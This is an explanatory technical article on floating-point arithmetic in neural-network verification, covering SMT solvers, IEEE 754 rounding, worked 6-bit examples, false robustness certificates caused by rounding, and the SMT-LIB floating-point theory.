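# Floating-point logics in neural-network verification, and why their solvers are slower than those for real arithmetic

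## Neural-network verification, solvers and floating-point numbers

Neural-network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves statements about programs mathematically. It tries to prove or refute a claim about all the outputs a trained network can produce over a range of inputs. A proof covers every input in the range, whereas a test checks only one. Most verification tools treat the network as a function on the real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, where numbers have a fixed count of digits and most operations round their results. Some logics describe this arithmetic exactly, including the rounding, and programs called solvers decide their formulas. Researchers have so far applied these logics and solvers only to small neural networks, and the solvers are generally slower than those for real arithmetic.

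### Verification queries

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. A very common activation function is ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases before verification begins, so during verification they are constants and only the inputs vary.

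In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) write the usual kind of property as an implication: if the input x lies in a region D_in, then the output f(x) lies in a region D_out. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes local robustness as the most widely studied case. In local robustness, D_in contains every input within a small distance ε of a sample, such as all slightly altered versions of a photograph, and D_out contains the outputs that give the sample's correct class the highest score. Other properties are specific to an application. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that a prototype collision-avoidance network for unmanned aircraft always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

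Verifiers usually check such a statement by searching for an input that violates it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) defines a verification query as a network f, a set P of inputs and a set Q of unwanted outputs. The query is satisfiable (SAT) if some x in P has f(x) in Q, which makes x a counterexample to the property. Otherwise, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds.

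A SAT answer is much easier for others to check than an UNSAT answer. Anyone can confirm SAT by running the network on the counterexample and checking the output. UNSAT covers infinitely many real inputs, or an enormous number of floating-point ones, and Elboher and colleagues note that its written proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### SAT solvers and SMT solvers

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas whose basic statements concern numbers or other data, such as s = x + 4. The theory fixes the meaning of the symbols. For example, + means exact addition in the theory of the reals, but addition followed by rounding in a theory of floating-point numbers, such as the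 one in the SMT-LIB standard for solver input.

A single artificial neuron is enough to show how the work proceeds. It takes an input x between 0 and 1 and computes

y = ReLU((x + 4) − 4),

and the property to prove is that y is at most x. Over the reals the 4s cancel, y equals x, and the property is true. As a query with the property negated, the neuron becomes a list of statements that must all hold together:

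- 0 ≤ x and x ≤ 1
- s = x + 4
- t = s − 4
- either (t ≥ 0 and y = t) or (t < 0 and y = 0)
- y > x

The fourth line is ReLU, written as a choice between two cases. Katz and colleagues describe the standard architecture for such formulas, DPLL(T), as a SAT solver coupled to a theory solver. The SAT solver treats each basic statement as a true-or-false variable and does no arithmetic. It picks one case of the "either … or", say t ≥ 0 and y = t, and passes the resulting list of equations and inequalities to the theory solver, which does the arithmetic and never has to handle an "or". Here the theory solver finds that y = t = s − 4 = x, which contradicts y > x. It returns the few statements that conflict, and the SAT solver adds a rule that forbids that combination. In the remaining case, t < 0 and y = 0. Since t = x still holds, x is negative, which contradicts the first line. Both cases fail,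 so the answer is UNSAT, which means the property holds over the reals.

For a network with n ReLUs, a plain encoding of this kind can make the solver check as many as 2^n combinations of cases. Katz and colleagues found it practical only for very small networks and built their own solver, Reluplex, to postpone or avoid most of the case splitting. Another, quite different method for floating-point formulas is bit-blasting, which translates every arithmetic operation into a Boolean circuit and passes the whole problem to a SAT solver.

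### Sound and complete

A verifier may answer "true", "false" or "unknown". In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) define it as sound if every property it declares true is true, and as complete if it declares every true property true. Either quality is easy to achieve without the other. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Szász and colleagues point out that a program that searches for counterexamples by trial and error, and answers "true" whenever it finds none, is complete if the trials run the real implementation of the network. It is not sound, because the search may miss a counterexample. A decision procedure is an algorithm that ends with the correct answer, SAT or UNSAT, for every formula of its logic, so a verifier built on it is both sound and complete for the properties that the logic can express.

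Many fast verifiers give up completeness. They compute bounds that are certain to enclose the true values but may be wider than necessary. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of networks, gives this over-approximation as the reason such a tool can answer "don't know" about a property that is true. The neuron above shows how this happens. If x is in [0, 1], then s is in [4, 5], so t is in [0, 1], and so y is in [0, 1]. These bounds are all correct, and even tight, but they don't record that y and x move together. The tool therefore can't rule out that y is 1 while x is 0, so it can't prove that y is at most x.

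A verification tool can be sound with respect to the real-valued network, which is the mathematical function, or the floating-point network, which is what the computer evaluates. A tool that declares the neuron's property true is right about the real-valued network, but whether it is right about the floating-point network depends on the number format.

### Floating-point formats

Floating-point numbers are the most common way of approximating real numbers in computers (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023, in the survey *Floating-point arithmetic*). They work like scientific notation in base two. Each has a sign, a significand (a fixed number of leading digits) and an exponent, which places the binary point. Nearly all modern hardware follows the IEEE 754 standard. Its 32-bit format, float32, has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 stored bits of significand. Manino and colleagues note that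 float32 is the default in the main machine-learning libraries, PyTorch and TensorFlow, although specialised hardware often uses 16 or even 8 bits.

A format with 6 bits obeys the same rules and is small enough to write out whole. It has 1 sign bit, 3 exponent bits and 2 stored bits of significand. An ordinary ("normal") number has the value ±1.ff × 2^(E − 3) in binary, where ff are the two stored bits and E is the exponent field read as an integer from 1 to 6. The leading 1 is the same for every normal number, so the format does not store it. It is the hidden bit, and with it the significand has 3 bits. The number 5, for example, is 1.01 × 2² in binary, so its exponent field is 101 and its stored bits are 01. These are the non-negative values:

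| Exponent field | Values | Gap between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0.0625, 0.125, 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| 001 | 0.25, 0.3125, 0.375, 0.4375 | 0.0625 |
| 010 | 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 011 | 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 101 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 |
| 110 | 8, 10, 12, 14 | 2 |
| 111 | +∞ and three patterns for NaN | – |

From 0.25 upwards the gap doubles with each power of two. Small numbers lie close together and large ones far apart.

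The top and bottom rows hold the special cases. In the row 000 the hidden bit is 0 instead of 1, which gives zero and three subnormal numbers, 0.0625, 0.125 and 0.1875. Without the subnormal numbers, there would be nothing between 0 and 0.25, and 0.3125 − 0.25 would have to be rounded to 0 or 0.25 instead of giving the exact result, 0.0625. The sign bit applies to zero as well, so there are two zeros, +0 and −0. They compare as equal, but 1/(+0) is +∞ and 1/(−0) is −∞. Results too large for the format, such as 8 + 8 here, also become infinity. NaN, short for "not a number", is the result of operations with no sensible value, such as 0/0 or ∞ − ∞.

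Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so if y is NaN, both y ≤ x and y > x are false. A floating-point query for violations of "y ≤ x" must therefore be written as "not (y ≤ x)". Writing it as "y > x", which is equivalent over the reals, would miss inputs that lead to NaN.

When the exact result of an operation falls between two numbers the format can store, the computer rounds. IEEE 754 requires the result of each basic operation (addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root) to be the exact result rounded once. The standard offers several rounding modes. The default, round to nearest with ties to even, picks the closer neighbour or, if the exact result lies halfway, the neighbour whose last significand bit is 0. In the 6-bit format, 4.5 therefore becomes 4 (stored bits 00) rather than 5 (stored bits 01), while 5.5 becomes 6 (stored bits 10). Because the standard fully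 determines these results, a logic can describe the operations exactly. The standard does not set the same requirement for functions such as tanh, whose results Manino and colleagues describe as dependent on the software library.

Rounding after every step makes addition non-associative, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) may differ. In the 6-bit format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 4 is 1 + 4 = 5, but (4 + 0.5) + 0.5 is 4, because 4 + 0.5 rounds to 4 each time. In an example from Szász and colleagues, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, evaluated from left to right, is 0 in float32 and 1 in the 64-bit format. The weighted sum inside a neuron is a long addition of this kind, and the usual mathematical notation for a layer does not specify its order. Proving something about the floating-point network therefore requires knowing the order in which the machine adds.

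### The neuron in six bits

In the 6-bit format, the input region [0, 1] of the neuron y = ReLU((x + 4) − 4) contains 13 values. The exact sum x + 4 lies in [4, 5], and the format has no values strictly between 4 and 5, so the addition rounds to 4 or 5. Subtracting 4 then gives exactly 0 or 1, and ReLU leaves both unchanged.

| x | Exact x + 4 | Rounded | y | Is y ≤ x? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | yes |
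| 0.0625 to 0.4375 (7 values) | 4.0625 to 4.4375 | 4 | 0 | yes |
| 0.5 | 4.5 (tie) | 4 | 0 | yes |
| 0.625 | 4.625 | 5 | 1 | no |
| 0.75 | 4.75 | 5 | 1 | no |
| 0.875 | 4.875 | 5 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | yes |

(Negative zero also satisfies 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, but it gives y = 0, so the property holds there.) So the property fails at exactly three inputs, 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875. The query is UNSAT over the reals but SAT in the 6-bit format, and any of the three inputs is a counterexample. The property holds at 0.5 only because of the rule for ties. If halves were rounded up, y would be 1 there and 0.5 would be a fourth counterexample. To give the right answer, a logic must therefore include the tie rule, since a general allowance for "some rounding error" does not determine what happens at 0.5.

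The example is contrived, since adding 4 and then subtracting it serves no purpose, but the same failure can occur in larger formats. In float32, the stored numbers between 2^23 and 2^24 are 1 apart, just as they are between 4 and 8 in the 6-bit format. So y = ReLU((x + 2^23) − 2^23) also gives 0 for x up to and including 0.5, and 1 above it. The property then fails at all 8,388,607 float32 numbers strictly between 0.5 and 1, and just above 0.5 the output is too large by almost a half. With the constant 4, the property still fails in float32, but never by more than 2^−22, about 0.00000024. The size of the violation depends on the format's spacing at the magnitude of the intermediate sum.

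Thirteen inputs are few enough to try by hand. Float32 has about 1.07 billion numbers between 0 and 1, and a computer can still try them all for a neuron with a single input. With two inputs there are more than 10^18 pairs, which is too many to try for most purposes.

### SoftSign in float32

SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), shows the same conflict between the two arithmetics in a function that networks do use. It is an activation function that often replaces S-shaped curves that take more computation. Over the reals, its output never decreases as the input grows. Manino and colleagues wrote this property as an assertion in a few lines of C, excluding infinities and NaN, and included it in a collection of test problems for software verifiers. A counterexample is a pair of inputs x₁ ≤ x₂ with SoftSign(x₂) below SoftSign(x₁). In the one they give, 15.0 yields 0.9375, while 15.00000286…, three float32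 steps higher, yields 0.93749994….

Those three steps explain the fall. The gap between float32 numbers is u = 2^−20 from 8 to 16 and 2u from 16 to 32. Since 1 + x lands just above 16, it has half as many nearby float32 values to round to.

| x | Exact 1 + x | Rounded 1 + x | Computed SoftSign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + u | 16 + u (tie) | 16 | 0.9375 + 2^−24 |
| 15 + 2u | 16 + 2u | 16 + 2u | 0.9375 |
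| 15 + 3u | 16 + 3u (tie) | 16 + 4u | 0.9375 − 2^−24 |

The tie rule makes the denominator too small at 15 + u, so the quotient is one float32 step above 0.9375. At 15 + 3u it makes the denominator too large, and the quotient is one step below 0.9375. The exact function rises between these two inputs, but by less than a fifth of a step, which is too little to outweigh the error in the denominator.

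A drop of 2^−24, roughly 0.00000006, is harmless by itself in most applications. Whether many such errors add up to a wrong decision depends on the whole network. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounding invalidated safety proofs that verifiers had produced using real arithmetic.

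## Where proofs over the real numbers fail on a computer

Rounding can invalidate a proof about a neural network in two places. The deployed network rounds when it computes its outputs, and the verifier usually rounds while it searches for a proof. Both are called "floating-point error", but they need different remedies.

The neuron y = ReLU((x + 4) − 4) can show each of them alone. A verifier that calculates exactly proves that y is at most x. This is true of the real-valued neuron but false of the 6-bit one, so the trouble comes entirely from the network's rounding. Now suppose that the verifier itself calculates in the 6-bit format, rounding to nearest, and has to check whether y is 0 for every x from 0 to 0.5. At the upper end it adds 0.5 and 4, gets 4 instead of 4.5, subtracts 4 and concludes that y never exceeds 0. The real-valued neuron outputs 0.5 there, so the verifier is wrong about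 the function it was analysing. (By luck, its answer is right for the 6-bit neuron.)

### Rounding in the verifier

Many complete verifiers translate a query into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative gets a variable that is 0 or 1 and selects one of its two cases. Jia and Rinard (2020) point out in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that MILP solvers typically compute in floating-point arithmetic and suffer from numerical error. They also cite wrong results that others had seen from two verifiers, Reluplex and the MILP-based MIPVerify, on large test sets.

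A small trial from July 2026 suggests that the problem persists. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot tested verifiers on nine of the 100 problems in a benchmark from the 2025 international verification competition. They switched off the quick counterexample searches that many verifiers run first, because these can settle a query before the main verification starts. αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier, then returned UNSAT on two problems that have counterexamples, as did the version of another verifier, PyRAT, that runs on graphics processors (GPUs). Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to floating-point arithmetic, but they did not trace them to particular rounded operations, so a programming error remains possible. In the competition, with the quick searches switched on, αβ-CROWN gave no wrong answers on this benchmark.

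One remedy is directed rounding. IEEE 754 has modes that always round down or always round up, so a verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting interval is certain to contain the exact value. In the example above, a 6-bit verifier with directed rounding would round 4.5 up to 5 and find that y lies between 0 and 1, which is imprecise but correct. PyRAT does this on ordinary processors. Its GPU version cannot, because it relies on PyTorch, which gives no control over the rounding mode. Directed rounding makes PyRAT slow, partly because the processor must keep switching modes, and in the trial this version finished only one of the nine problems within five minutes.

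The other remedy is exact arithmetic, either in the verifier or in a separate program that checks its proofs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes such a checker for Marabou, the successor of Reluplex. When Marabou answers UNSAT, it can output a proof built from Farkas certificates (lists of multipliers that expose a contradiction between linear inequalities). Desmartin and colleagues wrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover with exact arithmetic, and proved the checker correct. It rejects a proof if Marabou's rounding has made it invalid.

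A proof that passes this check still applies only to the real-valued network. The proof that y is at most x for the neuron would pass because it contains no mistake, but the 6-bit neuron would still output 1 when x is 0.625. Jia and Rinard make the same point about exact MILP solvers, whose results hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. They knew of no machine-learning library that supports this. Users should therefore specify whether a query concerns the real-valued or the floating-point network, and version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, a standard language for such queries, has separate types for real and floating-point numbers.

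### Rounding in the network

Jia and Rinard searched for images that a complete verifier declares robust even though the running network misclassifies a permitted variation. They trained two small networks, one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a variation could change each pixel by up to 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. They used the verifier MIPVerify with the commercial solver Gurobi.

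For each network they took 32 test images that MIPVerify had proven robust. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, then used it to find the permitted variation closest to being misclassified. Finally, they randomly changed that variation's pixels by up to 0.0000002, within the permitted range, and ran the network on the results. They repeated this for five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, two on an ordinary processor and three on a GPU, which gave 320 cases.

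The search succeeded in 82 of them, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10, and at least once for each of the five implementations. Of the 82, 32 were for the implementation that uses the Winograd algorithm, a faster method with larger rounding errors. The search succeeded in half of the cases that used this implementation. In 18 cases, the variation from MIPVerify was misclassified before any random change. All five implementations compute the same function over the reals, so a proof about that function cannot account for the differences between them.

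These results show that false proofs exist for ordinarily trained networks, but not how common they are, because Jia and Rinard moved every image to the edge of what the verifier could prove. The experiment also does not separate the two kinds of rounding. Gurobi computes in float64, so a false proof may come from its errors, the network's, or both.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, separates them by testing a verifier that doesn't round at all. It is a certifier that Tobler, Syeda and Murray had published in 2025. They had formally proved its program correct, and it computes with exact fractions. Its method is much simpler than solving a MILP. The margin of a classification is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competing class. A Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how fast the margin can change: if the input moves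 by a distance d, the margin changes by at most L × d. The certifier declares an input robust within distance ε if, for every competing class,

margin > L × ε.

For instance, if the margin is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the classification cannot change.

Because L has to hold for all inputs, it is usually much larger than the network's true sensitivity near any one of them. Murray found that this margin is still not enough to absorb the network's rounding errors. On each of three float32 networks, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, a search found 30 inputs that the certifier had declared robust within some ε but that had a differently classified neighbour within that distance. The search stopped at 30. Since the certifier's arithmetic is exact and its program formally verified, these failures come from the network's rounding.

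The distances depend on the number format:

| Format in which the network runs | ε in the counterexamples found |
|---|---|
| float16 | 4 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−3 |
| float32 | 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6 |
| float64 | 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |

In practice, users ask about much larger distances, 0.3 for the MNIST network and 0.25 and 0.141 for the other two. At these distances, Murray searched around every certified test image, considering only images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values, and found no counterexample in float32. The search can miss counterexamples, so this is not a proof, but the result is unsurprising because most test images pass the check by a margin much larger than the rounding errors of a normally trained float32 network. Jia and Rinard saw something similar with CROWN, a verifier based on over-approximation, which proved 29 of their 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the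 darkened ones.

That protection depends on the network's weights, which a real-arithmetic certifier doesn't check for rounding errors. When an adversary chose the weights, Murray found false certificates for ordinary test images at the standard distances too, on as many as 7.9% of the certified images for one network. The float32 errors are probably harmless at these distances for someone who trains a network and checks it for personal use, but accepting a stranger's network on the strength of a real-arithmetic proof is risky.

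### The order of a sum

Directed rounding accounts for rounding at every step, but Szász and colleagues explain why it often doesn't solve both problems. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always enclose the output of the real-valued network, even though the verifier computes in floating-point arithmetic, and practically sound if its bounds enclose the outputs that the deployed network actually produces. Interval analysis with directed rounding is theoretically sound, but it is practically sound only under further conditions, above all that the verifier and the network perform additions in the same order.

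In the 6-bit format, adding 4, 0.5 and 0.5 gives 5 if the two halves are added first and 4 in any other order. A verifier that adds the halves first never rounds, so its interval is [5, 5]. This interval contains the true sum but not the 4 that a network computes in another order.

The method works if the verifier performs the additions in the same order and format as the network. At each step, the result of rounding to nearest lies between the results of rounding down and rounding up, so the network's value stays inside the interval throughout. This reasoning also fails if the formats differ. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, a float64 verifier computes the interval [1, 1], while a float32 network computes 0.

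The order of the additions is often unknown. A library may split a long sum into blocks that the hardware adds in parallel, and the split can depend on the device and the library's version. On a GPU the order can even change between runs, so the same network gives slightly different outputs for the same input. Trying every order is practical only for very short sums. Three numbers can be added in 3 essentially different ways and ten numbers in 34,459,425, while a neuron in the first layer of an MNIST network adds 784 products.

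Szász and colleagues also argue that practical soundness is computationally much harder to achieve than theoretical soundness. Every verifier they tested produced false results about the deployed versions of specially built networks.

### Bounding the rounding error

A verifier can cover all the orders together if it gives up calculating the rounded result and only limits its distance from the exact one. Numerical analysts have long used a simple description of rounding for this purpose, the standard model. If "op" is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and fl(a op b) is the rounded result, then

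fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + d), with |d| ≤ u.

The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error of one operation. It is 2^−24, about 0.00000006, in float32 and 1/8 in the 6-bit format. For example, when 4 + 0.5 rounds to 4, d is −1/9. The model only bounds the size of d, so it is weaker than the IEEE 754 rule.

The formula applies only when the result is not too large for the format, because a small relative error cannot turn a finite number into infinity. If a product or quotient is subnormal, the limit on relative error no longer holds, so the model adds an absolute error of at most 2^−150 in float32. Sums and differences do not need this extra term because they are exact in that range.

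Some software departs from the model. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces float32 subnormal results with zero, and gave a modified error bound for such cases.

The bound for one operation leads to a bound for a whole neuron. Its weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ requires n multiplications and n − 1 additions. Each product is rounded once when it is formed, and then takes part in at most n − 1 additions, whatever the order. It therefore collects at most n factors of the form (1 + d). Leaving out the tiny subnormal term, the computed sum equals

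w₁x₁(1 + e₁) + … + wₙxₙ(1 + eₙ), with every |eᵢ| ≤ (1 + u)^n − 1 ≤ nu/(1 − nu).

The last step requires nu to be less than 1. The computed sum therefore differs from the exact one by at most nu/(1 − nu) times the sum of the absolute values |wᵢxᵢ|. Adding 4, 0.5 and 0.5 involves no multiplications, so two factors are enough. The error is at most (1.125² − 1) × 5, or about 1.33, and the resulting interval from 3.67 to 6.33 contains both possible answers, 4 and 5.

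The format makes an enormous difference to the bound. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which gives these limits for a neuron in the first layer:

| Format | u | nu/(1 − nu) for n = 784 | nu/(1 − nu) for n = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 2^−11 | 0.62 | no bound, since nu = 1.5 |
| float32 | 2^−24 | 0.000047 | 0.00018 |
| float64 | 2^−53 | 8.7 × 10^−14 | 3.4 × 10^−13 |

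In float16, the worst-case error for an MNIST neuron is thus 62% of the sum of absolute values. The more exact expression (1 + u)^n − 1 is still defined for 3,072 terms, but it permits an error of about 3.5 times that sum. Real errors are usually far smaller because upward and downward roundings partly cancel, but a worst-case bound cannot rely on this cancellation.

The bound is also loose when positive and negative terms in the sum cancel. In (x + 4) − 4, the result is never more than 1, but the bound allows for errors in proportion to the sum of the absolute values, which can be as much as 9.

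Jia and Rinard describe a way to eliminate the error using a bound on it. If every input to a layer is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, then every exact weighted sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the implementation error is guaranteed to be less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ gives the exact sum, regardless of the order of addition. The method requires a quantized network, so it changes the network as well as the proof.

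### A certifier with a rounding allowance

Murray builds a new certifier on the dot-product bound. The certifier cannot account for rounding with a larger Lipschitz constant, because rounding makes the output jump. The float32 neuron y = ReLU((x + 2^23) − 2^23) outputs 0 at x = 0.5 and 1 at the next float32 number, 2^−24 away. A constant that covered this jump would be at least 2^24, almost 17 million, so no input would pass the check.

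The certifier therefore keeps the constant L of the real-valued network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. Suppose that the network has computed a margin for the input x, and that x′ is any other input within distance ε. The argument has three steps. The true margin at x is at least the computed margin minus the rounding error at x. The true margin at x′ is lower than that by at most L × ε. The computed margin at x′ is lower again by at most the rounding error at x′. If E₁ limits the error at x and E₂ limits it everywhere within distance ε, the classification cannot change as long as

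computed margin − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

for every competing class.

To find E₁ and E₂, the certifier goes through the network layer by layer. The error starts at zero because the input is already a floating-point number. Each layer can amplify the error it receives by a factor that depends on its weights. It also adds new error from its own sums, and this error grows with the size of the numbers in them. Before each layer, the certifier also checks that no result can overflow, since the standard model wouldn't apply otherwise.

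The limits obtained in this way are often much too large. Before a network goes into use, its developer can tighten them by running it in float64 as well and measuring how far the float32 values in the hidden layers differ. The float64 run has rounding errors of its own, but their bounds are tiny and the certifier includes them. The measurements also replace worst-case estimates of how large the values inside the network can become. The share of test inputs that the certifier declares robust then changes as follows:

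| Network | ε | Real arithmetic | Float32, bounds only | Float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

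The loss is large only for CIFAR-10. Murray traces it to the ratio between the size of the input and ε. A CIFAR-10 image is a long list of numbers and ε is small, so the allowance for rounding, which grows with the input, is about as large as the allowance L × ε for the change of input. Network size doesn't explain the loss, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses little more than one percentage point.

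The certifier loses no certificates to rounding in float64, but it certifies no inputs in float16. Murray also found counterexamples at the largest distances in float16, so the method fails where rounding matters most. Part of the failure comes from assuming that the hardware both multiplies and adds in float16. Many accelerators multiply float16 numbers but add the products in float32, and Murray leaves a bound for this case to future work.

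The certifier rejects every false certificate from the counterexample searches. It takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after seconds to a few minutes of preparation per network. Murray proved the underlying theorems in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that runs the checks is unverified.

For comparison, Murray ran ERAN, a public verifier that accounts for rounding at each multiplication. On four of five image networks, its float32 mode certified almost nothing. Even a version that Murray modified to undercount the rounding kept only between 1.3% and 70% of its real-arithmetic results on those four, counting inputs that were both certified and correctly classified. The new certifier kept at least 76.6% on all five. Each percentage is relative to the tool's own real-arithmetic results, and the two tools can't be ranked directly this way because they certify differently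 shaped regions around an input. The results do suggest that one allowance for rounding at the output can lose far fewer certified results than many small allowances that grow from layer to layer.

### Rounding-aware solvers

Other researchers have added safe rounding to solvers that search. Tsao and Talbot propose JET, a solver based on continuous constraint programming. Each variable in the network starts with an interval of possible values, which the solver narrows with directed rounding, using the equations between variables. Each equation can be used in both directions. For example, if s = x + 4 and x is in [0, 1], the solver narrows s to [4, 5]. If another constraint then raises the lower bound of s to 4.5, the solver raises the lower bound of x to 0.5.

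When no interval shrinks any further, JET cuts the widest input interval in half and treats the halves separately. It discards a part once some interval becomes empty, and it tests the midpoint of each remaining part as a possible counterexample. If it discards every part, it returns UNSAT. It leaves parts narrower than 10^−6 undecided, and then returns "unknown" unless it finds a counterexample elsewhere. JET represents ReLU as max(0, x), without the extra 0-or-1 variables of a MILP.

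In the trial on nine problems, JET found two counterexamples and ran out of time on the other seven. It gave no wrong answer but proved no property true. Its guarantee covers only the verifier's rounding, because its equations relate real numbers. For example, in a backward step, JET would conclude from s = 5 and s = x + 4 that x = 1. In the 6-bit format, s is also 5 when x is 0.625, 0.75 or 0.875, so JET would discard the three inputs at which the neuron violates its property.

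A MILP can account for the network's rounding by letting each computed value vary within an interval. *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents FMIPVerify, a verifier that does this. According to Murray, it is sound for the floating-point network, but its tests used MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of those the new Lipschitz certifier handles.

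Any method that replaces rounding with an interval of possible errors can fail to prove a true property. For example, the 6-bit neuron never outputs more than 1 for x between 0 and 1, but the standard model allows x + 4 to be as large as 5 × 1.125 = 5.625, and the result of subtracting 4 to be as large as 1.625 × 1.125, or about 1.83. A verifier that uses only this bound cannot prove that y is at most 1. Calculating with intervals in the network's own order of operations would prove it, because 4 and 5 are themselves 6-bit numbers, but this requires knowing that order.

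An error bound also doesn't provide a counterexample. When the check fails, some combination of errors within the limits would violate the property, but the actual rounding may never produce that combination. For the false property that y is at most x, the bound gives "unknown", and searching the real-valued neuron cannot help because it has no counterexample. A tester might find the counterexample 0.625 by running the 6-bit neuron on many inputs. To find it systematically, a solver has to represent the rounded value of x + 4 itself. Software verifiers that analyse a network's C code can do this, but none of the eight that Manino and colleagues tried solved even half of their 912 problems.

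## What a floating-point logic contains

A formula can represent the rounded value of x + 4 only if its language has a symbol for rounded addition. The SMT-LIB standard, which most SMT solvers use for their input, has one in its theory of floating-point numbers.

### Formats and rounding modes

Every value in an SMT-LIB formula has a type, or "sort". *FloatingPoint* (Tinelli and Brain, 2014), the official definition of the theory, gives each number format its own sort, written `(_ FloatingPoint eb sb)`. Here eb is the width of the exponent field in bits, and sb is the width of the significand with the hidden bit counted in. Float32 is `(_ FloatingPoint 8 24)`, although it stores only 23 bits of significand. IEEE 754 defines only a handful of formats, but in SMT-LIB eb and sb can be any whole numbers above 1. For example, `(_ FloatingPoint 3 3)` is a 6-bit format.

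To write a constant, the user gives its sign, exponent field and stored significand as bit strings. For example, `(fp #b0 #b101 #b01)` is 5 in the 6-bit format.

IEEE 754 sets aside several bit patterns for NaN, but the theory treats them all as one value. In the 6-bit format, six of the 64 patterns are NaN, so the 6-bit sort has 59 values. The theory has no function that turns a floating-point number into its bits, because NaN would have several possible results. Tinelli and Brain instead recommend declaring an unknown bit string b and requiring that b, read as a floating-point number, equals the original number.

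There are five rounding modes:

| Name | Direction of rounding | 4.5 becomes | −4.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNE | to nearest, ties to even | 4 | −4 |
| RNA | to nearest, ties away from zero | 5 | −5 |
| RTP | up, towards +∞ | 5 | −4 |
| RTN | down, towards −∞ | 4 | −5 |
| RTZ | towards zero | 4 | −4 |

Rounding modes have their own sort, so a formula can contain a rounding-mode variable. A user can then check whether a property fails under any of the five modes.

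### Operations

IEEE 754 gives its rounding rule in prose. *An Automatable Formal Semantics for IEEE-754 Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Brain, Tinelli and colleagues, 2015) defines the rule mathematically. It extends the real numbers with +∞, −∞ and NaN, maps the operands to this larger set, applies the exact operation there, and rounds the result back into the format.

The rounding step starts with two candidates, the largest value in the format that is at most the exact result and the smallest that is at least the exact result. The rounding mode selects one of them. To detect a tie, the definition uses a second format with one more significand bit. For the neuron at x = 0.5, the exact sum is 4.5 and the candidates are 4 and 5. The only number between them in the second format is 4.5, so this is a tie, and RNE selects 4.

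The same rule determines when a result becomes infinite. The largest finite number in the 6-bit format is 14, so the candidates for 8 + 7 are 14 and +∞. The extra bit would make 15 representable, so the sum is a tie. The stored bits are 11 for 14 and 00 for +∞, so RNE gives +∞. A sum of 14.5 would round to 14.

The symbols `fp.add`, `fp.sub`, `fp.mul`, `fp.div` and `fp.sqrt` take a rounding mode followed by their operands. Negation and absolute value need no mode because they change only the sign bit. The theory also has a remainder, a minimum, a maximum, and an operation that rounds to a whole number.

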